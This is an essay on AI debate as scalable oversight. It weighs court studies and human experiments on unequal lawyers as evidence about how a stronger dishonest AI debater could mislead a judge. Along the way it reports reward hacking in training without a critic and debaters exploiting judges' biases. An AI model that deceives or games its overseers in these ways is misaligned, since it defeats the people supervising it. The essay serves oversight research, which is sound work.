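# How far evidence about unequal human advocates applies to AI debaters

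## AI debate and the test for borrowing evidence from people

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides who is right. It is one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system that is better than its supervisor at the task. Someone who could never check a thousand-page proof may still be able to follow two experts arguing about one line of it. If each expert gains by exposing the other's mistakes, the argument should narrow to the line that determines whether the proof is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI.

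Courts have long relied on a similar principle, although the two lawyers are not always equally good. One may have more experience, more funding or more time with the documents. There is evidence from courts, laboratory trials and staged debates between people about what happens to verdicts when one advocate is much better than the other. It is not obvious how much of this evidence applies to AI debaters, because two AI systems may not differ in the ways that lawyers do, and may differ in other ways.

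### How a debate runs

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

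Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. The exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to choosing a holiday, but the argument for trusting the result is that Alice picked the objection most likely to win, so if that one failed, her others would have failed too. This inference depends on Alice's ability to find her best objection, so unequal skill between the advocates can make it unreliable.

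The proposal rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its authors treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, they hope the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Neither agent has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. The authors see this as a difference from legal argument, though they still think the law is a useful analogy.

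Experimenters usually depart from the original game and assign one debater a wrong answer, because they need a known falsehood to measure anything. They then call the debater defending the correct answer honest and the other dishonest, whatever either believes. Belief still seems to affect performance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models are more persuasive when their side matches their prior beliefs, although arguments against those beliefs were rated clearer and more relevant in pairwise comparisons.

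The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, in which the judge is a program H that must run in polynomial time, which roughly means fast. Alone, H can solve only easy problems. If one agent, Alice, supplies a proof x, H can solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP). If a second agent, Bob, can answer with an objection y, Alice wins only when she has an x that survives every possible y (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question). Each further exchange adds another quantifier. With polynomially many exchanges, H can solve every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

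The ∀y in that formula stands for a Bob who never misses a winning objection. The theorem therefore assumes two perfect players and gives no guarantee about a strong liar facing a mediocre critic. More recent theory has improved the guarantee without removing this assumption. An earlier design, prover-estimator debate, offered soundness only on average over a distribution of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which, on every individual question, honest and correct play is a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the opponent does), but a debater must still be able to carry out that strategy.

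Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

### Verdicts, training and consultancy

A debate can be run for its verdict, as in a court, but AI debate was originally proposed as a training method. The judge's decision serves as a reward, and over many debates the training algorithm reinforces whatever the winners did. Irving and colleagues note that after training, a user can take the agent's answer without running the debate, because training has already pushed the agent towards answers that hold up under attack.

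Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model in this way on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model played both a proposer, who offers a solution, and a critic, who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model kept fixed during training, voted eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. Without a critic, the proposer learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This failure is called reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and held up for many more training steps.

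A wrong verdict in court harms the people in that case, while one in training also rewards the trick that produced it, making the trick more likely to appear in later debates. Errors that favour no particular kind of argument should partly cancel out over thousands of debates, but errors that keep favouring the same kind accumulate. The direction of the judge's errors therefore matters at least as much as their number.

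Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for human experts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge may ask questions, but there is no opponent. They designed it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's output without being able to tell whether it is true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

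In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, unlike a real assistant, and this may explain some of the gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removed this requirement and found that debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

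### Ways for advocates to be unequal

The advocate gap is the difference in strength between two opposing advocates. Irving and colleagues recognized from the start that a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent can't expose. Their remedy was self-play, in which copies of one model compete. This addresses some sources of inequality better than others, because "strength" covers several things.

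Advocates can differ in skill, which covers both finding the good argument and putting it well. They can also differ in resources. A law firm can put six associates on a case, and an AI developer can use best-of-N, generating N candidate arguments and keeping the one a scorer rates highest. Advocates may hold different information, and the formal model in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) allows for this by letting each debater have its own imperfect view of the world. Finally, advocates can differ in effort, since one with every other advantage can still hold back. Two copies of one model should have equal skill but can still differ in resources, information and effort.

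Another factor is the difficulty of the assigned side, which depends on the case rather than the advocate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had to run each match twice with the sides swapped, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The true answer is not always the easier one to defend. An online post, *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, gives the example of a simple, attractive economic claim whose rebuttal might need a slim textbook, with something on every page for the opponent to attack.

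Even the speaking order can favour one side. In the six-pixel game, the honest agent won 90.4% of the time when the liar moved first and 87.4% when it moved first, with nothing else changed.

The judge gap is the difference in ability between the advocates and the judge, and it can be large even when the advocate gap is zero. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and varied the judge. Lay people went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy gave them no gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. Results can therefore vary with the judge even when the advocates are evenly matched, and evidence about equally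 able advocates before a weak judge is poor evidence about unequal advocates before an expert one, or the reverse.

### A toy model of the advocate gap

A little arithmetic helps here. The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not estimated from any data:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + g))

P(correct) is the chance that the judge decides for the honest side. The truth advantage, t, is how much being right helps a debater when both debaters are equally strong. The advocate gap, g, is the honest side's strength minus the dishonest side's. Skill, resources, information and effort count toward g, and the difficulty of the assigned side counts toward t. With t = 1, the model gives these results.

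| Situation | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Equal advocates | 73% |
| Honest side stronger by 1 | 88% |
| Dishonest side stronger by 1 | 50% |
| Gap of 1, stronger advocate on a random side | 69% |
| Dishonest side stronger by 2 | 27% |

The quality of advocates can strongly affect who wins but have little effect on judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. In one example, a litigant who is in the right has an 88% chance of winning with a lawyer one unit better than her opponent's, and a 50% chance with a lawyer one unit worse. If she is in the wrong, the chances are 50% and 12%. Either way, the better lawyer raises her chance of winning by 38 percentage points. This difference is called the outcome swing. But if the better lawyer is on the right side as often as on the wrong one, judge accuracy is 69%, compared with 73% when the lawyers are equally good. The loss is small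 because the correct verdicts gained when the better lawyer is on the right side offset most of those lost when the better lawyer is on the wrong side. Court studies mostly measure the outcome swing.

If the liar is always the stronger advocate, accuracy falls to 50% with a gap of 1 and to 27%, far worse than a coin toss, with a gap of 2. If the liar is only sometimes stronger and the gap is 1, accuracy is 88% minus 38 percentage points times the fraction of cases in which the liar is stronger. When that fraction is below about 0.39, unequal advocates produce more accurate verdicts than equal ones. Which side tends to have the advantage therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

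Random inequality is nearly harmless only while it is small. When a gap of 3 favors a random side, the honest side wins 98% of the time if it has the advantage and 12% if it doesn't, for an average of 55%.

The logistic shape has precedents in the debate literature. Khan and colleagues predicted win rates from Elo ratings, the chess rating system, and gave each AI debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between a debater's two ratings corresponds to t (one unit in the toy model is about 174 Elo points). This difference was positive, and an AI judge was right about 76% of the time when copies of the strongest model debated each other. The difference also grew as debaters became more persuasive, so a fixed t is a simplification, and a pessimistic one on the study's reading-comprehension task. Stronger judges separated good debaters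 from bad ones more sharply, so a fuller model would let the weights of both t and g depend on the judge gap.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, fitted a similar curve to verdicts from 369 people who read AI debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. A side therefore does about 17 points better when it uses such a trick than when its opponent does. The toy model implies little harm to accuracy if both sides use the tricks equally often, but liars have more reason to use them. The estimate also covers only rewrites that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, since the experimenters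 discarded the rest.

### People as stand-ins for AI debaters

The idea of learning about AI debate from people goes back to Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. No AI system could then hold a natural-language debate worth judging, but they argued that researchers should not wait. Researchers could replace the two AI debaters with people and keep the human judge, which would make the debate a social-science experiment that needs no machine learning. They most wanted to know whether people are good enough judges. They suspected that debate corrects a judge's biases if the judge is above some threshold of quality and amplifies them otherwise, though they called this only an intuition.

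Each experiment was meant to test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Debaters picked at random might not answer this, since honesty could come out ahead merely because none of them had learned to lie well. The task also had to be one where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, the false answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check at least some facts.

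Two of their informal trials show what can go wrong. In one, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was before a judge who could check only a single pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the test by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because a human liar cannot invent consistent details that fast. In the other trial, on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could not see the confusion and never corrected it.

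Irving and Askell warned that experts in a subject have mostly practised telling the truth about it, so a win for the honest side may show only that the other side lied badly. This error always makes debate look better than it is. They wanted to know how judges perform against the best possible debaters, so experimenters would have to train debaters before measuring judges. They admitted that it is hard to generalise from people to future AI systems. They trusted relative findings, such as one debate format beating another, more than absolute ones. They also found a failure with human debaters more believable than a success, because they thought alignment gets harder as systems improve.

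They also assumed that the two sides would be reasonably well matched, and set the debaters' ability aside so they could study the judge. Evidence about the effects of unequal advocates has to come from outside the experiments they had in mind.

Their practical reason for using people no longer holds, because AI systems now debate fluently. Human evidence is still useful because it covers unequal advocates, who are common and often argue over matters with high stakes. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between different models, but they measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of one model. Carro and colleagues also set a model against itself.

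### When a human finding carries over

A finding about people carries over to AI debate if the mechanism that produced it is also present in AI debate and the quantities involved stay within the range observed in people.

The requirement about mechanism has established precedents. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's principle that a sound analogy needs a causal connection in the known case and no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the new one. *External validity and policy adaptation* similarly argues that a public policy's success in a second place depends on how its mechanism interacts with local conditions.

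The 15-second trick fails this part of the test because it relies on people being slow to invent details, and a language model defending a falsehood may not be. The computer-science trial does better. In it, an honest advocate lost because nobody could see what the judge had misunderstood, and the same can happen to an AI debater whenever the judge reads a finished transcript in silence.

The requirement about range is easier to overlook. In the toy model, someone who had only seen random gaps of 1 would report that inequality lowers accuracy by four points. At a gap of 3, it lowers accuracy by 18 points, even though the mechanism is the same. The direction of an effect may well hold outside the observed range, but its size should not be trusted.

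Any such test faces an objection known as the "extrapolator's circle", which Khosrowi (2019) discusses in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Methods for applying a result to a new population can require so much knowledge of that population that the original study becomes redundant. If establishing that a mechanism operates in AI debate took a full set of AI debate experiments, the human evidence would add nothing. The objection is strongest against borrowing exact numbers and weaker against ruling findings out, since nobody needs a debate experiment to learn that a language model can produce fluent detail quickly. Confirming that a mechanism is present takes more work, and AI debaters must be measured, at least roughly, before a figure from human advocates can be applied to them.

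## What court studies of stronger and weaker lawyers measure

Courts are the largest source of evidence on how much a better advocate helps, with thousands of real cases where a lot is at stake. Most of this evidence is hard to interpret because clients and lawyers choose each other. A famous defence lawyer may win often because she is good, or because she turns down cases she expects to lose. Innocent defendants may be willing to spend more on a lawyer than guilty ones. A district attorney may give the weakest cases to the best prosecutors, who will then look worse than they are. A simple comparison of win rates doesn't separate a lawyer's skill from these differences in who takes which case.

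*Slipping Away from Justice* (Shinall, 2010) traces attempts to isolate the effect of lawyers' skill on trial outcomes back to 1919. It describes a 1991 review of twelve studies that compared public defenders, court-appointed lawyers and privately hired ones. Many of the twelve studies reached opposite conclusions.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If a court assigns cases at random, every lawyer should receive about the same mix of strong and weak cases, so a large enough difference in results must come from the lawyers. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compare this to baseball, where one game reveals little about a hitter, but over a season all the hitters face roughly the same pitchers. Few courts assign cases this way. Abrams and Yoon contacted more than fifty public defender offices in the United States, and the overwhelming majority did not use random assignment.

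### Philadelphia's one-in-five rule

Philadelphia assigns lawyers almost at random to poor defendants in murder cases. From April 1993, a clerk kept a log of people charged with murder who could not afford a lawyer, and every fifth one went to the public defender, a non-profit organisation with salaried lawyers. The other four got private lawyers appointed by judges and paid by the county. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) followed 3,157 of these defendants, from cases between 1994 and 2005. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and most of their criminal history, as they should be if assignment was close to random.

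Defendants did not always keep the lawyer they were assigned. Some later hired their own, and the public defender had to give up others because of conflicts of interest, such as having once represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, 59.2% of the defendants assigned to the public defender had a public defender, and so did 15.5% of the rest. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would have reintroduced the selection problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by original assignment and then scaled up the difference to account for these changes.

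Defendants assigned to the public defender were 6.7 percentage points less likely to get a life sentence. But the assignment changed the kind of lawyer for only about 44 of every 100 defendants, so the effect of actually having a public defender was 6.7 divided by 0.44, or about 15 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. The last column of the table gives an estimate that also adjusts for the charges and the defendant's background.

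| Outcome | Assigned an appointed lawyer | Assigned the public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

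In relative terms, public defenders cut murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The estimate for murder convictions is the least certain. The adjusted reduction of 11 percentage points is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Without the adjustments, the reduction is only 5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The reduction in life sentences remains statistically significant in both checks.

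Public defenders' clients were much more likely to plead guilty than appointed lawyers' clients, and about as likely to be convicted of at least one charge. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, while appointed lawyers took similar clients to trial with little benefit. Better courtroom argument may also have helped the public defenders' clients. In 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by a public defender and the other by an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted on every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

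The comparison is between two ways of organising a defence. The public defender put two lawyers on every case, along with investigators, while most of the appointed lawyers worked for low flat fees. The two groups of lawyers therefore differed in resources and effort at least as much as in skill. The pattern in San Francisco is similar but weaker. In *Make or Buy*, Shem-Tov compared co-defendants in the same case and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%.

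Older methods would have missed most of the effect found in Philadelphia. When Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer they actually had, adjusting only for recorded differences, the effect on murder convictions disappeared and the effect on life sentences shrank from 16 points to 5. A study without random assignment that finds no lawyer effect is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

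### Differences between individual lawyers

Abrams and Yoon compared individual lawyers using records from the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. They could do this because the office assigned its lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would fall on those dates, and kept one lawyer on each case from start to finish. Many other offices pass cases from one lawyer to the next, as on an assembly line (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025, *Assembly-Line Public Defense*), which makes it hard to credit a result to any one lawyer.

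The data covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases that opened between 2003 and 2005. Thirty-nine percent of the defendants went to prison or jail. Defendants whose lawyer was at the 10th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those whose lawyer was at the 90th. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the lawyers averaged only about 156 cases each, and even equally able lawyers would have had somewhat different results. But Abrams and Yoon's statistical tests rule out luck as the whole explanation. Their figure for sentence length is harder to use, because the article gives the gap between the same two percentiles as 1.2 months in its introduction and 5.8 months in its results.

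Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, dealt with luck more carefully. They used data from Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. A rotating list there matches private lawyers with defendants who cannot afford one. They analysed 180 lawyers and 20,895 misdemeanour charges filed between 2013 and 2022. Their method, which comes from research on schoolteachers, defines a lawyer's quality, or "value-added", as how much the lawyer raises the chance that a charge is dismissed.

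They estimated it in three steps. They began by predicting each charge's chance of dismissal from the type of charge, the defendant, the court and the month, and took the difference between the prediction and what happened. They then averaged these differences for each lawyer, leaving out the month in question so that no case could help to predict itself. Finally they multiplied the average by

λ = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ / N)

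where σ²ᵤ is the variance between lawyers, σ²ₑ is the variance between one lawyer's cases, and N is the number of cases the lawyer handled. A lawyer with few cases gets a small λ, which pulls the estimate towards the average. A short run of good results therefore counts for less than a long one.

About 53% of the charges ended in dismissal. A lawyer one standard deviation better raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, and moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th raised it by 6 points. The effect on the chance of jail was smaller, at about 0.8 points for one standard deviation. These effects are much smaller than those from Las Vegas. The correction for luck may be the reason, but the charges were also less serious and the main outcome was different.

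Lawyer quality mattered about twice as much for Black defendants as for white defendants. The lawyers who were best at winning dismissals for Black defendants were hardly better than average for white defendants. If a lawyer's strength depends this much on the client, a single number for the gap between advocates, like g in the earlier toy model, omits that variation.

Black defendants' extra benefit from the top tenth of lawyers came mainly on charges that are hard to prove, such as those that depend on intent. For charges where the evidence is usually clear, such as driving on an invalid licence, Mikdash and colleagues could not distinguish the extra benefit from zero. This fits the intuition that advocacy matters most when the evidence leaves room for argument.

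### Jury trials and the missing effect of defence skill

Shinall's own results seem to contradict these studies. She used data on 320 felony jury trials in the Bronx, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, DC, which the National Center for State Courts had collected to find out why juries deadlock. The judge, the jurors and the opposing lawyer had each rated the lawyers' skill on a scale from 1 to 7. None of the three ratings of the defence lawyer was statistically significantly related to the verdict or the sentence. But when jurors rated the prosecutor one point higher, the probability of conviction was about 30 percentage points higher. Shinall concluded that the public worries too much about bad defence lawyers and too little about differences between prosecutors, who matter more because they carry the burden of proof.

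The finding about prosecutors is weaker than it looks. A juror who finds a case convincing will probably think well of the person who presented it, so the juror's rating may partly reflect the verdict they were already leaning towards. Judges and defence lawyers sat through the same trials, and their ratings of the prosecutor did not predict the outcome.

The null result for the defence also has problems. Shinall estimates that each extra point in the jurors' rating of the defence lawyer is associated with a 4-percentage-point fall in the probability of conviction, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the effect could be large or zero. The lawyers were not randomly assigned. Shinall also controlled for the number of witnesses, experts and exhibits on each side as a measure of the strength of each case, but finding a useful witness is part of what a good lawyer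 does. About 80% of the defence lawyers were court-appointed, so, as Shinall notes, the sample may include no outstanding ones.

Both sets of results could still be right. Shinall studied only trials, and lawyers seem to achieve most of their results before trial. In Las Vegas, far fewer than 5% of felony cases went to trial. In Travis County, the best lawyers' extra help to Black defendants came through dismissals before trial. Mikdash and colleagues take this as a sign that it had little to do with judges or jurors. In Philadelphia, plea bargains seem to account for much of the difference. A good defence lawyer may be good at getting charges dropped and knowing which cases to fight, but not much better than a bad one at persuading jurors.

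An older study also found no significant effect of rated courtroom skill on trial outcomes, though it covered only fifty trials. As Shinall recounts, the psychologists Daniel Linz, Steven Penrod and Elaine McDonald sent students to watch the trials and rate the lawyers, and collected ratings from jurors and the lawyers themselves. Prosecutors rated themselves much as the jurors did, while defence lawyers greatly overrated their own performance.

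If this reading is correct, the court studies have limited relevance to AI debate, because debate lacks the mechanism behind much of the measured lawyer effect. A debate before a judge resembles a trial, but it has no prosecutor who can drop the charge, and when an experimenter has assigned the two answers, there is no lesser charge to settle on. Some of the same skill might still matter, since a debater also has to choose which points to contest and which to concede. But the 14 points from Las Vegas are not a sound estimate of how far a stronger AI debater would move a judge.

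### Repeat players and appeals

Appeals look like a more promising comparison because the lawyers mainly argue about an existing record. But appellate judges are experts, unlike the judge in AI debate.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the best-known argument about unequal parties in court, distinguishes one-shotters, such as a person suing after a car accident, from repeat players, such as the insurance company on the other side. Repeat players know the procedure and the people who run the court, and they have specialist lawyers ready. They can also withstand losing an individual case, and they can settle one that looks likely to set a bad precedent and save their effort for a case that would set a better one. Lawyers are repeat players too, so a one-shotter who hires a good lawyer can gain part of the advantage.

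Political scientists have since looked for this advantage in American appeal courts. Abrams and Yoon cite work by Kevin McGuire on the Supreme Court, and by Susan Haire, Stefanie Lindquist and Roger Hartley on the federal courts of appeals, which found that lawyers with more litigation experience had more success. They also cite Timothy Johnson, Paul Wahlbeck and James Spriggs, who found that the grades Justice Harry Blackmun gave to lawyers' oral arguments correlated with the Supreme Court's decisions.

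Abrams and Yoon object that none of this work used randomly assigned cases. Galanter's own argument strengthens the objection, because if repeat players settle the cases they would lose, they will win most of the rest even if they argue no better than anyone else. Blackmun's grades may have the same weakness as the jurors' ratings, since a justice could easily think more highly of an argument he already agreed with.

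Appeals have a further drawback as evidence about accuracy. When the Supreme Court settles what a statute means, its reading becomes the correct one for legal purposes, so there is no separate answer to check it against. Whether a defendant fired a gun, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the court decides.

### From changed outcomes to wrong verdicts

Anderson and Heaton point out that, under nearly every theory of punishment, the choice of defence lawyer should not affect the result. They call its effect pure "noise". Their point only partly supports the conclusion that unequal lawyers make verdicts less accurate.

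If outcomes differ depending on the kind of lawyer, some of them must be errors. Suppose the 11-point difference in murder convictions in Philadelphia is exactly right. Then in at least 11 of every 100 cases, the kind of lawyer determined whether the court convicted the defendant of murder. If every case has one right answer, one of the two outcomes must be wrong in each of those cases, so the average error rate across the two kinds of lawyer is at least 5.5%.

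The difference in conviction rates doesn't show which lawyers' clients received the wrong verdicts. About 56.5% of defendants with appointed lawyers were convicted of murder, and the estimate implies about 45.5% for those with public defenders. If 45.5% of the defendants really were murderers, the public defenders' clients could all have received the right verdict, and the appointed lawyers would have failed to prevent the conviction of some people who had not committed murder. If the true share was 56.5%, the appointed lawyers' clients could all have received the right verdict, and the public defenders would have helped some murderers escape conviction. The data are also consistent with a mixture of both kinds of error.

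These studies vary the defence lawyer without measuring how good the prosecutor is, so they also don't compare equal advocates with unequal ones. A better defence lawyer might create a gap in skill between the two sides or close one. Shinall raises the related objection to Abrams and Yoon that Las Vegas did not assign prosecutors at random, so the prosecution could have responded to a strong defence lawyer by sending a strong prosecutor.

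In Shinall's trials, neither side clearly had the stronger lawyers. The defence lawyers had practised for an average of 14 years and the prosecutors for about 9. Judges rated the defence slightly higher for skill, 5.1 against 4.9, but jurors rated the prosecution higher, 4.8 against 4.4.

A researcher who wanted to compare verdicts with the truth would also find few verdicts. Around 90% of criminal cases end in a guilty plea, according to estimates Abrams and Yoon cite. A plea to a lesser charge is a compromise and may not describe anything that happened. About two-thirds of civil cases end without a definitive ruling, and the terms of a settlement are often secret. Even when they are public, it can be hard to tell who won. Abrams and Yoon give the example of a firm that sues another for $100 million and accepts $30 million.

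Abrams and Yoon found that lawyers with ten more years in the office obtained sentences that were 17% shorter on average. Shorter sentences are good for the clients, but a sentence has no single correct length to compare them with. They are an improvement only if the judges were too harsh to begin with, and the data don't show whether they were.

Mikdash and colleagues' measure has a similar limitation by design. They count dismissals because a dismissal is the best result for the client, so a lawyer gets the same credit for freeing a guilty person as for freeing an innocent one. They acknowledge in a footnote that society may want more from a defence lawyer than the best result for the client.

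Criminal courts also have a different purpose from AI debates. They require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt rather than trying to be right as often as possible, so a court that follows its rules perfectly will still acquit some people who committed the crime. A judge in an AI debate usually picks the side that seems more likely to be right. Shinall's explanation for the importance of prosecutors is that they carry the burden of proof. This would apply to AI debate only if the rules placed a similar burden on one debater.

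### What a record of the truth would require

Exonerations are an obvious source of such a record, since they identify people whom a court wrongly convicted. Talia Roitberg Harmon and William Lofquist used them in *Too Late for Luck* (2005), which Anderson and Heaton cite, as do Abrams and Yoon. They compared death-row prisoners who were later exonerated with executed prisoners whom they considered innocent, and found evidence that the lawyer's skill affected the outcome. If everyone in the comparison was innocent, a better outcome for the defendant was also a more accurate one. The other studies cannot establish that better outcomes were more accurate.

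But a sample of exonerated prisoners contains no guilty people, so it cannot show how many guilty people good lawyers set free. It also includes only errors that somebody uncovered. That usually takes a capable lawyer, so prisoners who had one are probably overrepresented.

Another difficulty is that a court can find that a lawyer did a bad job without deciding whether the verdict was wrong. This happened in the case that led Clark County to adopt random assignment. In 1982 the authorities there charged Roberto Miranda with stabbing a man to death. An inexperienced public defender represented him, and he was sentenced to death. The Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1996 because his lawyer had been ineffective, and the county later settled his lawsuit for $5 million. The weak defense may well have led to a wrong verdict, but the court did not decide who killed the victim.

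To close the gap properly, researchers would need to combine random assignment like that used in Philadelphia with evidence of guilt that emerged later and did not depend on either lawyer. For crimes that leave DNA, they could test stored samples from every case, including acquittals. They would also have to measure the strength of the prosecutor. An easier option is to ask the judge in a jury trial for a private opinion on the verdict, but the judge has heard the same two lawyers as the jury and may have been influenced by them too.

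### Credentials and track records

Court data are much better at showing which lawyers win, and the winners are not the ones most people would pick. In Las Vegas, the rank of a lawyer's law school had no statistically significant effect on results. In Travis County, better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in quality. Knowing who the lawyer is helps far more. *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008) found that adding the lawyer's identity to a model of sentence length doubled the model's explanatory power.

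Experience was associated with better results in Las Vegas but slightly worse ones in Travis County, probably because lawyers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, even though cases were randomly assigned to lawyers. The average lawyer in the Travis County data had 21 years of experience, and lawyers who still accept misdemeanour appointments at that stage may differ from colleagues who moved on. The Journalist's Resource's *Public defenders, attorney quality and trial outcomes* describes a study by Michael Roach that supports this explanation. It found that the quality of the lawyers who took appointments in an Ohio county changed with the other work available to them.

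Hiring can hide the value of a credential in the same way. An office that hires a graduate of a low-ranked law school has probably seen other strengths in that person, such as high grades or a talent for argument. Law school rank then predicts very little about performance among the office's hires, even if it would predict a good deal among lawyers in general.

AI developers may judge a debater's strength by the size of the model or its scores on standard tests, much as people judge lawyers by their credentials. These measures might be better guides than a law degree, because the selection that weakens credentials as a guide among lawyers need not operate among models. A safer lesson from the courts is that strength is best estimated from results over many comparable cases, with a correction for luck. Khan and colleagues' Elo ratings are a record of this kind. They also split the ratings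 by whether the debater was arguing for the right or wrong answer, which no court could do for its lawyers because it has no independent record of the truth.

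## Human experiments in which the right answer is known

An experimenter who sets the question knows the answer and can count wrong verdicts directly, which avoids the main problem with court records. Psychologists, political scientists and AI researchers have run contests of this kind between human advocates, some as trials and some as debates. But to show how unequal advocates affect accuracy, an experimenter must also make the advocates unequal on purpose, and most of these researchers wanted to compare procedures.

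### Lawyers who bought their facts

Defenders of the adversary system often argue that partisan lawyers search harder for evidence than neutral ones would. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this on 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in an invented criminal case. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only question was whether the stabbing was justified.

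Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, then chose which ones to send to the judge. Each new fact cost more points than the one before, and the students believed their points would affect their pay. Lind and colleagues told half of the students to win for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's own side.

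When half or more of the facts favoured their side, the partisans bought about as many as the neutral students did. When three-quarters of the facts went against them, they bought about 26 on average, compared with 20 for neutral students in the same position. They then sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their side, whereas neutral students sent roughly the mix they had found.

Lind and colleagues paired the students afterwards to work out what a judge would have received from both lawyers together. In the table, the first number in each split is the share of facts favouring the partisan or, where both lawyers have the same role, the side with the weaker case.

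| Lawyers | Facts found | Facts sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two partisan | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two partisan | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| Partisan against neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Partisan against neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| Partisan against neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

With two partisans and lopsided evidence, the weaker side's share of the facts rose from 25% to 36%. By a rough calculation, nearly all of this increase came from the weaker side searching longer. The partisan with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful, while the one with the strong case bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. If each sent only the helpful ones, 7 of the 20 facts sent, or 35%, favoured the weaker side. Had both bought the same number, the split would have stayed at 25–75.

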